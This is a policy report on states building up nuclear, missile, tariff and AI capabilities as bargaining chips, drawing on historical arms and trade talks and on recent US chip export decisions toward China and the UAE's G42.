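Secrecy is some evidence that a state doesn't intend to trade its programme away, since it would have to reveal the programme to do so. Iran and Libya both preferred to build in secret, and offered to trade under pressure. North Korea, by contrast, made no effort to hide its preparations for further missile tests after its 1998 launch, though it had hidden the missiles' development until then. But hiding a programme at first doesn't prove that a state wants to keep it, because South Korea's experience gives any state a reason to stay quiet until its programme is hard to stop.

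Pakistan is a more ambiguous case. In June 1979, US State Department officials thought that it wanted nuclear technology partly as a bargaining chip, and that it might stop short of a weapon if offered enough in return. Pakistan did ask for more military aid in exchange for restraint, but by 1985 it was producing significant amounts of weapons-grade uranium.

These cases can't show how often the hope of a reward leads a state to build a nuclear programme, because Volpe selected states that had the technology and used it to bargain. That leaves out states that considered the same plan and decided against it, perhaps because they expected to be punished. It also leaves out any state that built in the hope of an offer and never received one. A buyer that saw only the seven cases might overestimate how common this behaviour is and underestimate how many governments had been deterred from trying.

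*Leveraging Latency* (Volpe, 2023) acknowledges that the gamble failed for many states. The book adds a detailed study of West Germany and again finds that too much capability makes a promise harder to believe. But the evidence on advanced programmes in Volpe's original sorting comes from only two countries, North Korea and Iran. Both were enemies of the United States, while Italy, West Germany and Japan were allies with modest programmes. Some of the apparent effect of an advanced programme may therefore be due to hostility.

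Volpe's way of measuring how firm a promise was also has a problem. In 1994 North Korea's promise was part of the Agreed Framework, so the strong promise and the successful deal arrived together. His measure would be more convincing if he judged how believable each promise was before knowing whether the other side had accepted it. He does try to rely on what officials thought at the time, and he argues that North Korea's later cheating doesn't show that its promise looked empty in 1994.

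### The same reward for every member

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, Article IV gives all parties the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and membership brings access to foreign technology and fuel under inspection. This differs from a buyout because a state doesn't gain a larger right by building a larger programme before it joins.

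The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered every state the same terms, but those with advanced technology could ask for something extra in return for accepting them. West Germany gave Moscow a list of demands before it would sign, Italy delayed ratification, and Japan held back its signature until it had a deal on Okinawa. An AI agreement with equal benefits for all members could face the same problem if it badly needed a few powerful states to join.

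The treaty also lets members enrich uranium and reprocess fuel as long as inspectors can check that the use is peaceful. A member can therefore reach the stage where Volpe says a state has the most bargaining power without breaking the rules. North Korea was a member when it built its reprocessing plant, and it used the threat of leaving the treaty to bargain.

Critics' more basic complaint is that civilian nuclear help can bring a state closer to a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann makes this case in his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*, arguing that "Atoms for Peace" programmes cause nuclear insecurity. Volpe gives some supporting examples. India's 1974 nuclear test followed years of generous civilian transfers and led suppliers to tighten their rules. Foreign help may also explain much of the difference between Japan's eight years and Iran's 17, although Japan was far more industrialised.

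One reply is that foreign help often doesn't work. Alexander Montgomery, another scholar of proliferation, found that less developed states may struggle for years to turn foreign designs and components into working plants, because they lack the practical knowledge. He argues that assistance can sometimes even hold a programme back.

Help can also make a state easier to punish. Japan's reactors depended on foreign uranium and its economy on foreign trade, so once it had joined the treaty, its suppliers could have harmed it badly if it had built a bomb. Volpe thinks this is a large part of why the United States believed Japan's promise. A provider may therefore do better to give help that depends on its continued cooperation, such as fuel, and to be much more careful with anything that lets the recipient carry on alone. Stafford and Trager's laggard wants the opposite, since it relies on learning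 from the leader to protect itself against being cut off.

### Buying out allies before they build

If a state's bargaining power peaks when it first masters enrichment or reprocessing, the obvious time to make an offer is before then. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe, 2017) recommends that the United States offer its allies and partners large packages of political, economic and military help in return for giving up the option to enrich or reprocess, but only at the earliest stage of development. Volpe considered the programmes in Japan and South Korea already too mature for this to work, and Saudi Arabia and Jordan better candidates.

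Volpe thought the other tools were becoming less effective. Denying technology works less well when a state can get it from France, Russia or eventually China, and sanctions against an ally hurt both sides. The Obama administration had asked some partners to give up enrichment and reprocessing as a condition of civilian nuclear cooperation, an arrangement known as the "gold standard". The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan agreed, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia were much harder to convince.

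An early buyout resembles the payments in Spaniel's model, with the further advantage that the recipient would have no laboratories or officials that stood to lose from the deal.

The provider would be making concessions to prevent something a state only might do. Volpe names moral hazard as a high risk of his own proposal. In 2015 Saudi Arabia promised to match Iran's enrichment capability while it was seeking a formal defence treaty and weapons from the United States. Making that promise was far easier than building centrifuges. If Washington had responded with large concessions, other partners could have started showing an interest in enrichment too.

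## Building up before arms and trade talks

In most arms and trade talks both sides give something up, whereas in a buyout one side pays and the other stops. Each side in the talks therefore has a reason to arrive with more than it wants to keep. It also has to let the other side see the build-up, because a bargaining chip is useless if the other side doesn't know about it. A state hoping for a buyout, by contrast, may hide its programme until other states can no longer easily punish it.

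How much a state gains from a build-up depends on the rule the two sides agree on. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each and both expect a treaty, and one builds 20 more before the talks.

| What the treaty requires of each side | Missiles left without the build-up | Missiles left with the build-up | Extra missiles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the present number | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Scrap 50 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
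| Scrap half | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Keep no more than 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Keep half of what it had a year earlier | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If both sides add 20 missiles to their 100 and then scrap half, each ends with 60. They are still level, so neither has gained an advantage from the extra missiles it paid for. Neither could safely have held back alone, because it would have ended with 50 against the other's 60.

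The two sides usually negotiate the rule for setting limits as well as the numbers. A state that has built more will argue for a freeze or a percentage cut, so it may build even if a fixed ceiling is more likely. It may also hope to trade its extra weapons for something else, such as territory or limits on another kind of weapon.

### Germany's navy bill of 1912

By 1912 Germany and Britain had been competing to build battleships for more than a decade. Under Germany's existing navy law, construction was about to fall from four large ships a year to two. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, had prepared a bill to add three battleships and many sailors, and to keep more of the fleet ready for battle.

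Two businessmen, Albert Ballin in Germany and Ernest Cassel in England, helped arrange talks, and the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin in February. Kaiser Wilhelm II announced the bill the day before Haldane arrived. Mental Floss, a popular magazine, treats the bill as part of a long-term strategy to extract concessions. In this account, the German government believed the naval race would eventually force Britain to let Germany dominate Europe in return for a promise to leave British colonies alone.

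That fits the Kaiser better than Tirpitz. In *Doomed to failure*, Röhl (2014) writes that the Kaiser took Britain's readiness to talk as proof that it was afraid of his fleet. Tirpitz suspected a British trick to stop the fleet plans. He thought the fleet was the only way to make Britain accept Germany as an equal, and he wanted it more than anything Britain was likely to offer in exchange.

The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had told the Kaiser in January that an agreement would bring Germany "a great colonial empire", with the Portuguese and Dutch colonies and the Belgian Congo, none of which belonged to Britain. Haldane's suggestions in Berlin were smaller and included the islands of Zanzibar and Pemba.

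Germany also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the mission, describes how Britain would not give Germany firm assurances in exchange for naval concessions. Britain still refused after Bethmann dropped his demand for absolute neutrality and proposed a pledge that would depend on who the aggressor was.

Tirpitz was willing to start the new ships later but not to give them up. The talks failed, and the German parliament passed the bill that spring.

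So Germany traded nothing and had to pay for the ships. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, Britain's navy minister, told Parliament that Britain would lay down two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing programme. Three extra German battleships would mean six extra British ones, leaving Germany further behind than if it had added none. *Britannia Victorious?* (Seligmann, 2024) recounts that Hugh Watson, the British naval attaché in Berlin, thought Britain's resolve had finally discredited the Germans who wanted a still larger fleet.

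The British came to Berlin hoping to slow German shipbuilding, but the Kaiser took their visit as a sign that shipbuilding worked. Anyone who offers a state something in return for restraint risks the same reaction.

### A missile defence that the United States half wanted to sell

When President Richard Nixon took office in 1969, the Soviet Union was rapidly adding long-range nuclear missiles. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes him as wanting as many weapons programmes under way as possible, to have something to bargain with. The most important was Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. Nixon wanted Congress to fund it so that he could secure a halt to the Soviet build-up.

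The Pentagon proposed a dozen Safeguard sites in March 1969. Five months later the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first phase, which covered two sites, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began that November.

Half the Senate wanted to scrap the American missile-defence system, so it was not obviously a strong bargaining chip. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) explains how this opposition changed the American position. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had wanted all 12 missile-defence sites. When they realised that Congress wouldn't pay for them any time soon, they began to favour a strict treaty, which would at least hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would allow the United States. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to limit each side to one or two sites, and the Soviet side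 accepted the principle at once.

Then the Senate seemed to grow more willing to defend missile fields in the Midwest, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the United States demanded four sites for itself and one for the Soviet Union. The two delegations argued about this for most of a year. The Americans reduced their demand to two sites against one, while the Soviet negotiators insisted on equal numbers.

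The Pentagon moved on to an even bigger plan, which would have placed thousands of short-range interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviet Union kept its single site around Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, concluded that the Soviets would accept only equal terms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, and a later agreement reduced this to one.

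The United States had therefore traded away most of a system that it had not built and might never have been able to pay for. It finished one site, in North Dakota, and the programme cost close to $6 billion. The site became fully operational in October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the next day.

In return, the United States got a five-year freeze on Soviet offensive missile launchers. A freeze favours the side that has built more, which by 1972 was the Soviet Union. Cameron reports that the deal capped the Soviet Union at 1,618 land-based launchers, when the United States had a little over 1,000. If they dismantled older launchers, the Soviet Union could have up to 950 launchers on submarines and the United States up to 710. American officials replied that the United States would still be ahead in warheads, because it was fitting several to each missile and the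 agreement didn't limit that.

### The cruise missile finds other uses

The other American bargaining chip was the long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead. After the 1972 agreements, Laird asked Congress for money to develop one for submarines. In 1973 Kissinger encouraged the Pentagon to continue with a version for bombers, partly because he wanted something to trade in the next round of talks.

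The armed forces had not been very enthusiastic about the missile, but it turned out to be cheap, accurate and hard to detect. By the mid-1970s the Pentagon was resisting limits on it. Kissinger reportedly complained that he had not expected the generals to fall in love with it.

The United States gave up very little of the cruise missile programme in the SALT II treaty of 1979. The treaty limited how many cruise missiles each bomber could carry and postponed the deployment of long-range versions on land and at sea until the end of 1981. The Senate never approved it. The air force later bought about 1,700 of the bomber version, and the navy's Tomahawk became a standard weapon in conventional wars. Kissinger had promoted the programme partly as a cheap bargaining chip, but it cost billions of dollars and continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

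### NATO announces its missiles in advance

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. West Germany in particular worried about how far it could rely on American protection. On December 12, 1979, NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and, at the same time, to offer talks on limiting such weapons. Of the American missiles, 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 were a land-based version of the Tomahawk.

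NATO made this decision four years before the first missiles were due. The Soviet Union knew how many were coming, when they would arrive and that an agreement might reduce the number. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel all of them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of this type.

Moscow refused, and the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. The Soviet delegation then walked out of the talks. The talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the whole category. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each side checked the other's work.

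This was the only one of the four build-ups that ended with both sides giving up everything they had built. The American missiles had cost several billion dollars and set off enormous street protests in western Europe. The treaty came four years after the first deployments, and until then both sides had missiles in Europe that could reach their targets within minutes.

### Why bargaining chips survive the bargain

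Volpe found that a nuclear programme gains supporters as it grows, which makes it harder to trade away. The American programmes had the same problem. The Pentagon also began demanding something in return before it had anything new to defend.

Nixon needed the Defense Department and his conservative supporters to accept the 1972 agreements. Cameron writes that, partly to win them over, the Nixon administration pressed ahead with studies for the MX missile, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber, all of which the agreements allowed. Laird insisted that American promises to allies would not remain believable without such improvements.

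This was more than a trick by the military, because the allies' trust rested partly on American technical superiority. Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, said the government couldn't now tell them that this superiority made no difference. If they had lost that trust, some might have wanted nuclear weapons of their own. Cameron argues that modernisation helped to preserve the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. He sees the same balance in the Obama administration, which cut American and Russian forces under the New START treaty while planning a complete overhaul of the American arsenal.

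Officials may also keep a bargaining chip because they expect its value to rise. Laird and Packard thought American advantages in electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defence. So they fought for the right to keep one working site and to go on testing, even though a complete ban would have made Soviet cheating easier to detect. They also wanted a clause that let either side withdraw. Maurer concludes that they saw the treaty as a way to hold off Soviet deployments until the United States was ready to build more. The United States used the withdrawal clause to leave the treaty 30 years later, in 2002.

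A provider that pays for restraint could face a similar attitude. The recipient's officials may support a deal because they think their programme needs a few more years of research anyway, and they will try to keep the laboratory open.

### The case that building up worked

Many American officials believed, with some evidence, that the Soviet Union negotiated seriously only because the United States was building weapons. Moscow initially rebuffed President Lyndon Johnson's proposal to limit missile defences. In June 1968 the Senate voted to fund Sentinel, the predecessor of Safeguard, and within days the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to talk. Missile defence was the subject that worried Moscow most when the framework for the 1972 agreements came together. The Soviet side probably wouldn't have conceded anything for limits on a system that the United States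 wasn't planning to build.

The 1987 treaty is even better evidence. The Soviet Union refused to trade all its missiles for all the American ones when the American missiles were only planned, but accepted the same basic trade after they had arrived. It destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

There are other explanations for both agreements. By 1968 the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in nuclear weapons, and Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that it wanted to turn its growing power into diplomatic influence and prestige. On this account, the Soviet build-up brought about the talks at least as much as the American one did. By 1987 the Soviet leaders who had refused Reagan's offer in 1981 were dead, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West. He might have accepted a deal on SS-20s even if NATO had deployed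 fewer missiles.

The White House had also become more willing to deal with Moscow, which Cameron credits partly to the protests against Reagan's early policies. So the deployments may have helped to produce the treaty partly by frightening voters in the countries that accepted them.

The Safeguard negotiations allow a narrower test, because the American demands changed during the talks. Having some missile defence programme probably brought the Soviet Union to an agreement. But the later attempts to get credit for four sites, and then for thousands of interceptors, gained nothing, and the final treaty was based on the equal limits that the Soviet side had accepted in April 1970. If the two sides will settle on equal ceilings, a state may need enough of a programme to be taken seriously, but building more than that gains it nothing.

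NATO's timing also mattered. It tied its missiles to an offer before it built them, which gave the Soviet Union four years to prevent every deployment. A government that builds first and decides later what it would accept in return gives its rival no such chance, and the rival may well respond by building more, as Churchill did.

### Tariffs set high in order to come down

A tariff is a much cheaper bargaining chip than a battleship, because a government can raise a tariff by passing a law and collect revenue from it while waiting for other countries to make concessions.

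Germany passed a law of this kind in 1902, when its trade treaties from the 1890s were about to come up for renewal. Those treaties set the duty on imported wheat at 3.50 marks per 100 kilograms. The new law set a general duty of 7.50 marks once the old treaties ended, but allowed negotiators to go as low as 5.50 for countries that signed new ones. Russia and Switzerland responded by preparing higher tariffs of their own.

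The new treaties, which took effect in 1906, set the duty on wheat at 5.50 marks. This was 27 percent lower than the duty in the 1902 law, but 57 percent higher than the duty under the old treaties. Germany's partners had therefore made concessions for a reduction that still left their farmers worse off than before the talks.

German landowners wanted protection from cheap grain, and would have liked even more of it, so the wheat duty wasn't only a bargaining chip. The law set a lower limit for their benefit, which meant the negotiators could trade away only part of the increase.

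Bargaining tariffs can also fail outright. Italy raised its tariffs in 1887 and ended its trade treaty with France, hoping for a better one. France retaliated, and the two countries fought a tariff war that lasted about a decade. Italian exports to France fell by more than half.

Historians can calculate how far duties rose before talks more easily than they can say why. Landowners, factory owners and finance ministers may all support the same increase, though only some of them are thinking about the negotiations. Even the size of the later cuts can be uncertain. Some 130 countries or customs areas made tariff concessions in the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994. *Market Access Advances and Retreats* explains that they accepted legal maximums, known as bound rates, but no legal duty to cut tariffs by a specified amount. There is therefore no official measure of the reductions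 they exchanged.

A bound rate, the highest tariff a country has promised to charge, can be well above the tariff it actually charges. Suppose a government charges 10 percent and promises never to charge more than 25. The promise gives its partners some security, but their exporters still pay 10 percent, and the government can later raise the tariff to 20 percent without breaking its promise.

The most obvious padding in the Uruguay Round was in agriculture. Governments agreed to replace quotas and similar barriers with tariffs that gave the same protection, and then to reduce those tariffs. They calculated the tariffs themselves, using prices from 1986 to 1988, when low world food prices made their barriers equivalent to high tariffs. Many set starting tariffs well above the protection their farmers had actually been getting. Economists called this "dirty tariffication". Governments did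 it by overstating their existing barriers, without adding new ones.

### Promising not to improve one's position

Governments preparing for the Uruguay Round tried to prevent such behaviour. Their September 1986 agreement at Punta del Este, Uruguay, included a "standstill" that was to begin at once and last until the talks formally ended.

The countries taking part promised not to introduce restrictions that broke the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed most world trade, and to go no further than a specific problem required when using their legal right to restrict trade. Each also agreed not to take "any trade measures in such a manner as to improve its negotiating positions". This wording comes from a draft dated the day of the agreement, found among a White House economic adviser's papers in the Reagan Library's *GATT (1 of 2)* (2025).

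Only the last promise deals directly with bargaining tariffs. It covers measures that are legal and could be sensible on other grounds. For example, a country that had never promised to limit its steel tariff could legally raise it from 10 to 30 percent, then ask for concessions in return for bringing it back to 10. Under the standstill, it could still raise the tariff, but not for the purpose of winning those concessions.

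Poorer countries had pressed hard for a commitment of this kind. They had less to retaliate with and had already seen one such promise fail. Governments had agreed in 1982 to hold back on protectionism, but a Latin American meeting complained in 1986 that the industrial countries had not kept their word, according to SUNS (1986), a news service on trade and development. That June, ten developing countries proposed starting the new talks only once standstill commitments were in effect (Raghavan, 1986, *MTNs in Goods, After Commitments on Standstill and Rollback*).

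The second half of that title refers to a further promise to phase out existing restrictions that broke the rules, without asking for concessions in return. Without that condition, a country could have won concessions by ending restrictions it had no right to impose, and countries that had followed the rules would have had less to bargain with.

GATT's *Mid-Term Meeting* (1989) records that the negotiators also agreed in 1989 to measure tariff cuts from the bound rate or, where a country had no bound rate, from the rate it normally applied in September 1986. A country that raised an unbound tariff in 1987 would therefore get no credit for reversing the increase. Countries would also receive recognition for opening their markets after June 1, 1986, so they didn't have to keep barriers just to have something to offer.

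Unlike the standstill, these two rules don't require anyone to decide why a government raised a tariff, because the increase earns the government nothing in the talks whatever the reason. But the rules came more than two years after the talks started, and until then countries could only guess how the negotiators would treat changes they had already made. The rules also didn't cover increases made before September 1986, though governments had by then known for some time that new talks were likely.

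### The record of the standstill

GATT set up a Surveillance Body to hear complaints about broken promises. By June 21, 1988, governments had made 21 complaints, 17 of them from developed countries. GATT's *Meeting on 21 June 1988* (1988) records that more than two-thirds concerned measures that allegedly broke the trade rules. Most of the others cited the promise about negotiating positions. *"Way Forward Has to Be Found", Says Surveillance Body* (Raghavan, 1988) reports a total of 23 by the end of October, brought by 11 participants against seven others. In two years, then, no more than seven complaints can have been mainly about a government trying to strengthen its negotiating position.

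That could mean that few governments did it, or that it was nearly impossible to prove. Argentina complained in 1988 that the European Communities had subsidised beef exports to Venezuela to improve their negotiating position. The European representative replied that the new sale only replaced 6,000 tons of beef that private exporters had sold Venezuela earlier, which the Venezuelan authorities had held back for sanitary reasons. He added that the trade rules allowed such subsidies. Argentina pointed out that the measure had come after the standstill began, and Uruguay found the European answer unsatisfactory.

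The Surveillance Body didn't decide who was right, because it had no mandate to. It usually just noted that the two sides disagreed. When Canada faced a complaint about its new limits on dairy imports, it similarly said that they were legal and had nothing to do with its negotiating position. New Zealand's representative thought Canada had imposed them for political reasons, because its dairy industry had demanded protection. If he was right, Canada had raised a barrier just before negotiating over it, but not necessarily to use it in bargaining.

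The monitoring may have had some effect. Greece lifted a ban on imported almonds after the United States complained, and the European representative credited the standstill surveillance. But the United States had also started an ordinary GATT dispute over the almonds, so it's hard to know which led Greece to lift the ban. Ordinary dispute panels also ruled against two American measures that governments had reported under the standstill, a tax on imported petroleum and a customs fee. *Rollback "Understandings" So Far a Dead Letter* (Raghavan, 1988) says that a draft report from October 1988 listed no violation that anyone had corrected because of the Surveillance Body. Part of the problem was an argument that the commitments were only "political", so no procedure could lead to a binding decision about them.

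The promise to remove existing illegal barriers did worse. *Rollback Commitment Has Been a Failure* (Raghavan 1988) reports that a GATT spokesman conceded in June 1988 that it had failed. The European Communities had offered to lift some restrictions, but only if other countries made contributions too, even though the promise was supposed to require nothing in return. Uruguay's representative objected that the delay rewarded countries that had broken the rules and left those that had kept them at a disadvantage.

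The 1989 meeting adopted a more exact commitment for farm trade. Developed countries agreed to freeze support and protection until the end of 1990 and to report every six months. A country would pass a numerical test for market access if imports of each product had at least as much access in 1989 and 1990 as they had been given on average in 1987 and 1988. Outsiders could check this without knowing a government's motives. According to SUNS (1989), some governments had sent in their notifications by December 1989, but a notification doesn't show that a government complied.

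Later promises of this kind don't look much stronger. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, leaders of the G20 large economies promised to avoid new trade barriers for a year, and later renewed the pledge several times. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over from GATT in 1995, reports that the stock of import restrictions has grown steadily since 2009. In 2024 the restrictions in force covered an estimated 11.8 percent of world imports. These figures include countries that never made the pledge and years after it had lapsed. They also can't show how many more restrictions there would have been without it, and the crisis didn't lead to tariff increases on the scale of the 1930s.

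### What is different about AI

The United States and China could easily approach AI talks as Nixon approached SALT, each wanting as much under way as possible beforehand. If they expect an agreement to freeze their programmes at current levels, every large data centre a country finishes before the signing would raise the level it is allowed to keep. Finishing one early would help much less under equal ceilings, but neither country can be sure in advance which rule will apply.

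An AI build-up costs far more than a tariff and takes much longer. Germany could threaten its treaty partners with a wheat tariff four marks higher by passing a single law, whereas a government that wants another big data centre needs chips, power and perhaps two years. Build-ups purely for bargaining should therefore be rarer in AI than in trade, and easier to spot in time, at least when they involve something as big as a power station.

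A government can undo a tariff increase by restoring the old rate, and nothing remains of the increase except the money it collected. A missile buildup is harder to undo, because the engineers still know how to make the missiles. The 1987 treaty worked anyway, because building missiles takes a factory and a country needs many of them.

Knowledge is a much larger part of an AI programme than of a missile programme. If a state trains a powerful model so that it has something to give up, its researchers learn which methods work. The state can promise to delete the model, but it cannot prove that it has destroyed every copy, and it cannot hand back what the researchers learned. In the missile example, a ceiling of 50 made the 20 extra missiles worthless. A ceiling on computing power would not make an AI build-up worthless, because the state could use the discoveries it had made with the extra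 computers on the ones it was allowed to keep.

The trade rules that avoided arguments about motive also depended on good records. Negotiators could measure tariff cuts from the September 1986 rates because governments had published them. No government publishes a comparable schedule of its AI capabilities. Purchases of chips and electricity leave some record, so an agreement could count them from an earlier date, but it would miss improvements in the methods run on those chips. A standstill that banned AI projects intended to improve a negotiating position would probably draw the same answers as the Venezuelan beef case, because almost any data centre has a respectable civilian use.

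## What has happened in AI so far

Nobody seems to have documented a case of a state speeding up its AI programme to be paid for slowing it down. This is weak evidence that the incentive is harmless, because no government appears to have offered such a payment and states have therefore had little reason to prepare for one. A state that did speed up for this reason would probably also give a different explanation for it.

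In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) raised the related worry that states expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips first to keep some unmonitored capability. He gave no example of a state doing this. Such a state would want to keep its chips rather than sell them.

Two episodes more closely resemble the bargain this report is about. The United States let American companies sell AI chips to China, partly to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, dropped its Chinese suppliers and later received American investment and chips. Neither China nor G42 promised to slow its AI development in return.

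### Selling chips to China

The United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with weaker models that the rules allowed, including the H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then said in July that it would grant licences.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC that month that the aim was to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Developers who have written their programs for Nvidia chips need time and money to switch to chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Lutnick stressed that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best product.

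This gives a rival more computing power now in the hope of weakening its chip industry later, which is nearly the opposite of offering it a reward for restraint.

China's concession in return concerned rare-earth magnets rather than AI. Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a deal over the magnets, whose export China had restricted in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 ban a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks in Geneva and London. The American government had thus traded away a restriction it had imposed only three months earlier, much as governments once traded away newly raised tariffs.

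Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security weaknesses in the H20 and then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had offended Chinese leaders. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing power. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions added in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what a company shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls,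 argued that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had long argued that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States.

Beijing was slow to let the new chips in. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, although the United States had by then licensed more buyers. That month, analysts told Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training models but remained focused on self-sufficiency.

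The first H200 chips reached ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the internet company Tencent in August, when Chinese chips already dominated the Chinese market. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

By November several large Chinese internet companies each had about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and about 600,000 others were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 it announced, without explanation, that it had stopped shipping them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused the chips even before then, according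 to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

The plan to keep China dependent on American chips had mixed results. Chinese companies evidently wanted the chips, since their government needed to hold them back. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that a new American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres "sets everyone back in China". The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research suggesting that Chinese developers had trained leading models on Nvidia chips the United States had banned from export. But the Chinese government saw the dependence as a danger and gave its own chipmakers the customers they needed.

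### Did China hold out for something better?

China appears to have gained a better offer by refusing a weaker chip. Chinese regulators turned against the H20, and about four months later the United States offered the much more powerful H200. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Trump had approved the H200 partly because Huawei already sold systems with comparable performance. He was still making a similar argument on November 20, 2026, when he said that China makes chips too and that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

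If that was his reason, China got a better offer because its chip industry had become stronger. That would support one step in the objection to buyouts, which is that a state with a better alternative to a deal gets offered more.

But China then left most of the H200s in Hong Kong. A government that had built up its chip industry to get American chips would have taken them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* gives the more obvious explanation, that Beijing wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology. That also explains its treatment of the H20, without assuming that anyone in Beijing foresaw the H200.

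China may still have been refusing H200s in the hope of getting Blackwell, the next generation of Nvidia chips. If so, the tactic had stopped working. Trump never gave Nvidia the permission it had requested to sell Blackwell chips in China, and the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that his administration instead tightened its rules on November 16.

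The United States also had its own reasons to sell. Nvidia had lobbied for the sales for months, the tariff brought in money, and Trump had just met Xi Jinping and wanted good relations. Within his cabinet, Lutnick favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line.

China was a customer that could buy elsewhere, and the American seller improved its product to keep China's business. China was never offering to give up its AI programme for payment. A state can get better terms this way without intending to give up anything it has built.

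The chips in Hong Kong are also relevant to Barnett's fear of stockpiling. If Beijing expected a freeze at current levels, it would want those chips inside the country before the freeze began. Apparently, it either expects no such freeze or cares more about its chip industry.

The American rules of November 16 are a better candidate for a bargaining chip. They came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and they covered business worth more than direct sales. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that they could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, while direct sales, at $2.4 billion a quarter, would have been worth less than $10 billion a year. Washington could ask for something in return for relaxing the rules later, as it did with the H20.

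But nobody has shown that it planned to. Lawmakers in both parties were pressing for tighter controls, and Huang, the loudest advocate of selling to China, had just left Nvidia. Those would be sufficient reasons for a new rule at any time.

### G42 changes suppliers

G42 was founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so its business decisions are closely tied to government policy. It bought equipment from Huawei, worked with a Chinese genetics company on Covid tests and invested in ByteDance. By 2023 American officials feared that G42 could pass American technology to China, and the American government had begun requiring licences to export Nvidia's best chips to some Middle Eastern countries.

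In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions against G42. By February G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. In April Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and take a seat on its board, under a security agreement that the US and UAE governments supported.

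The chips took longer. In May 2025, during Trump's visit, the United States and the UAE announced a plan for an enormous data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which were far more powerful than anything China could legally buy.

The Chinese ties probably gave the UAE some leverage. American officials would have had less reason to court G42 if it had never bought from Huawei. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that the United States should export complete American AI systems so that its allies do not come to depend on its rivals. A state has more to gain from this policy if it could plausibly turn to China.

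However, G42 gave up the ties first. The chips were authorised almost two years after Xiao's announcement. A company using its Chinese suppliers as leverage would normally have kept some until the licences arrived. G42 looks more like South Korea in 1975, which dropped a French reprocessing plant because the United States could take away something South Korea needed much more.

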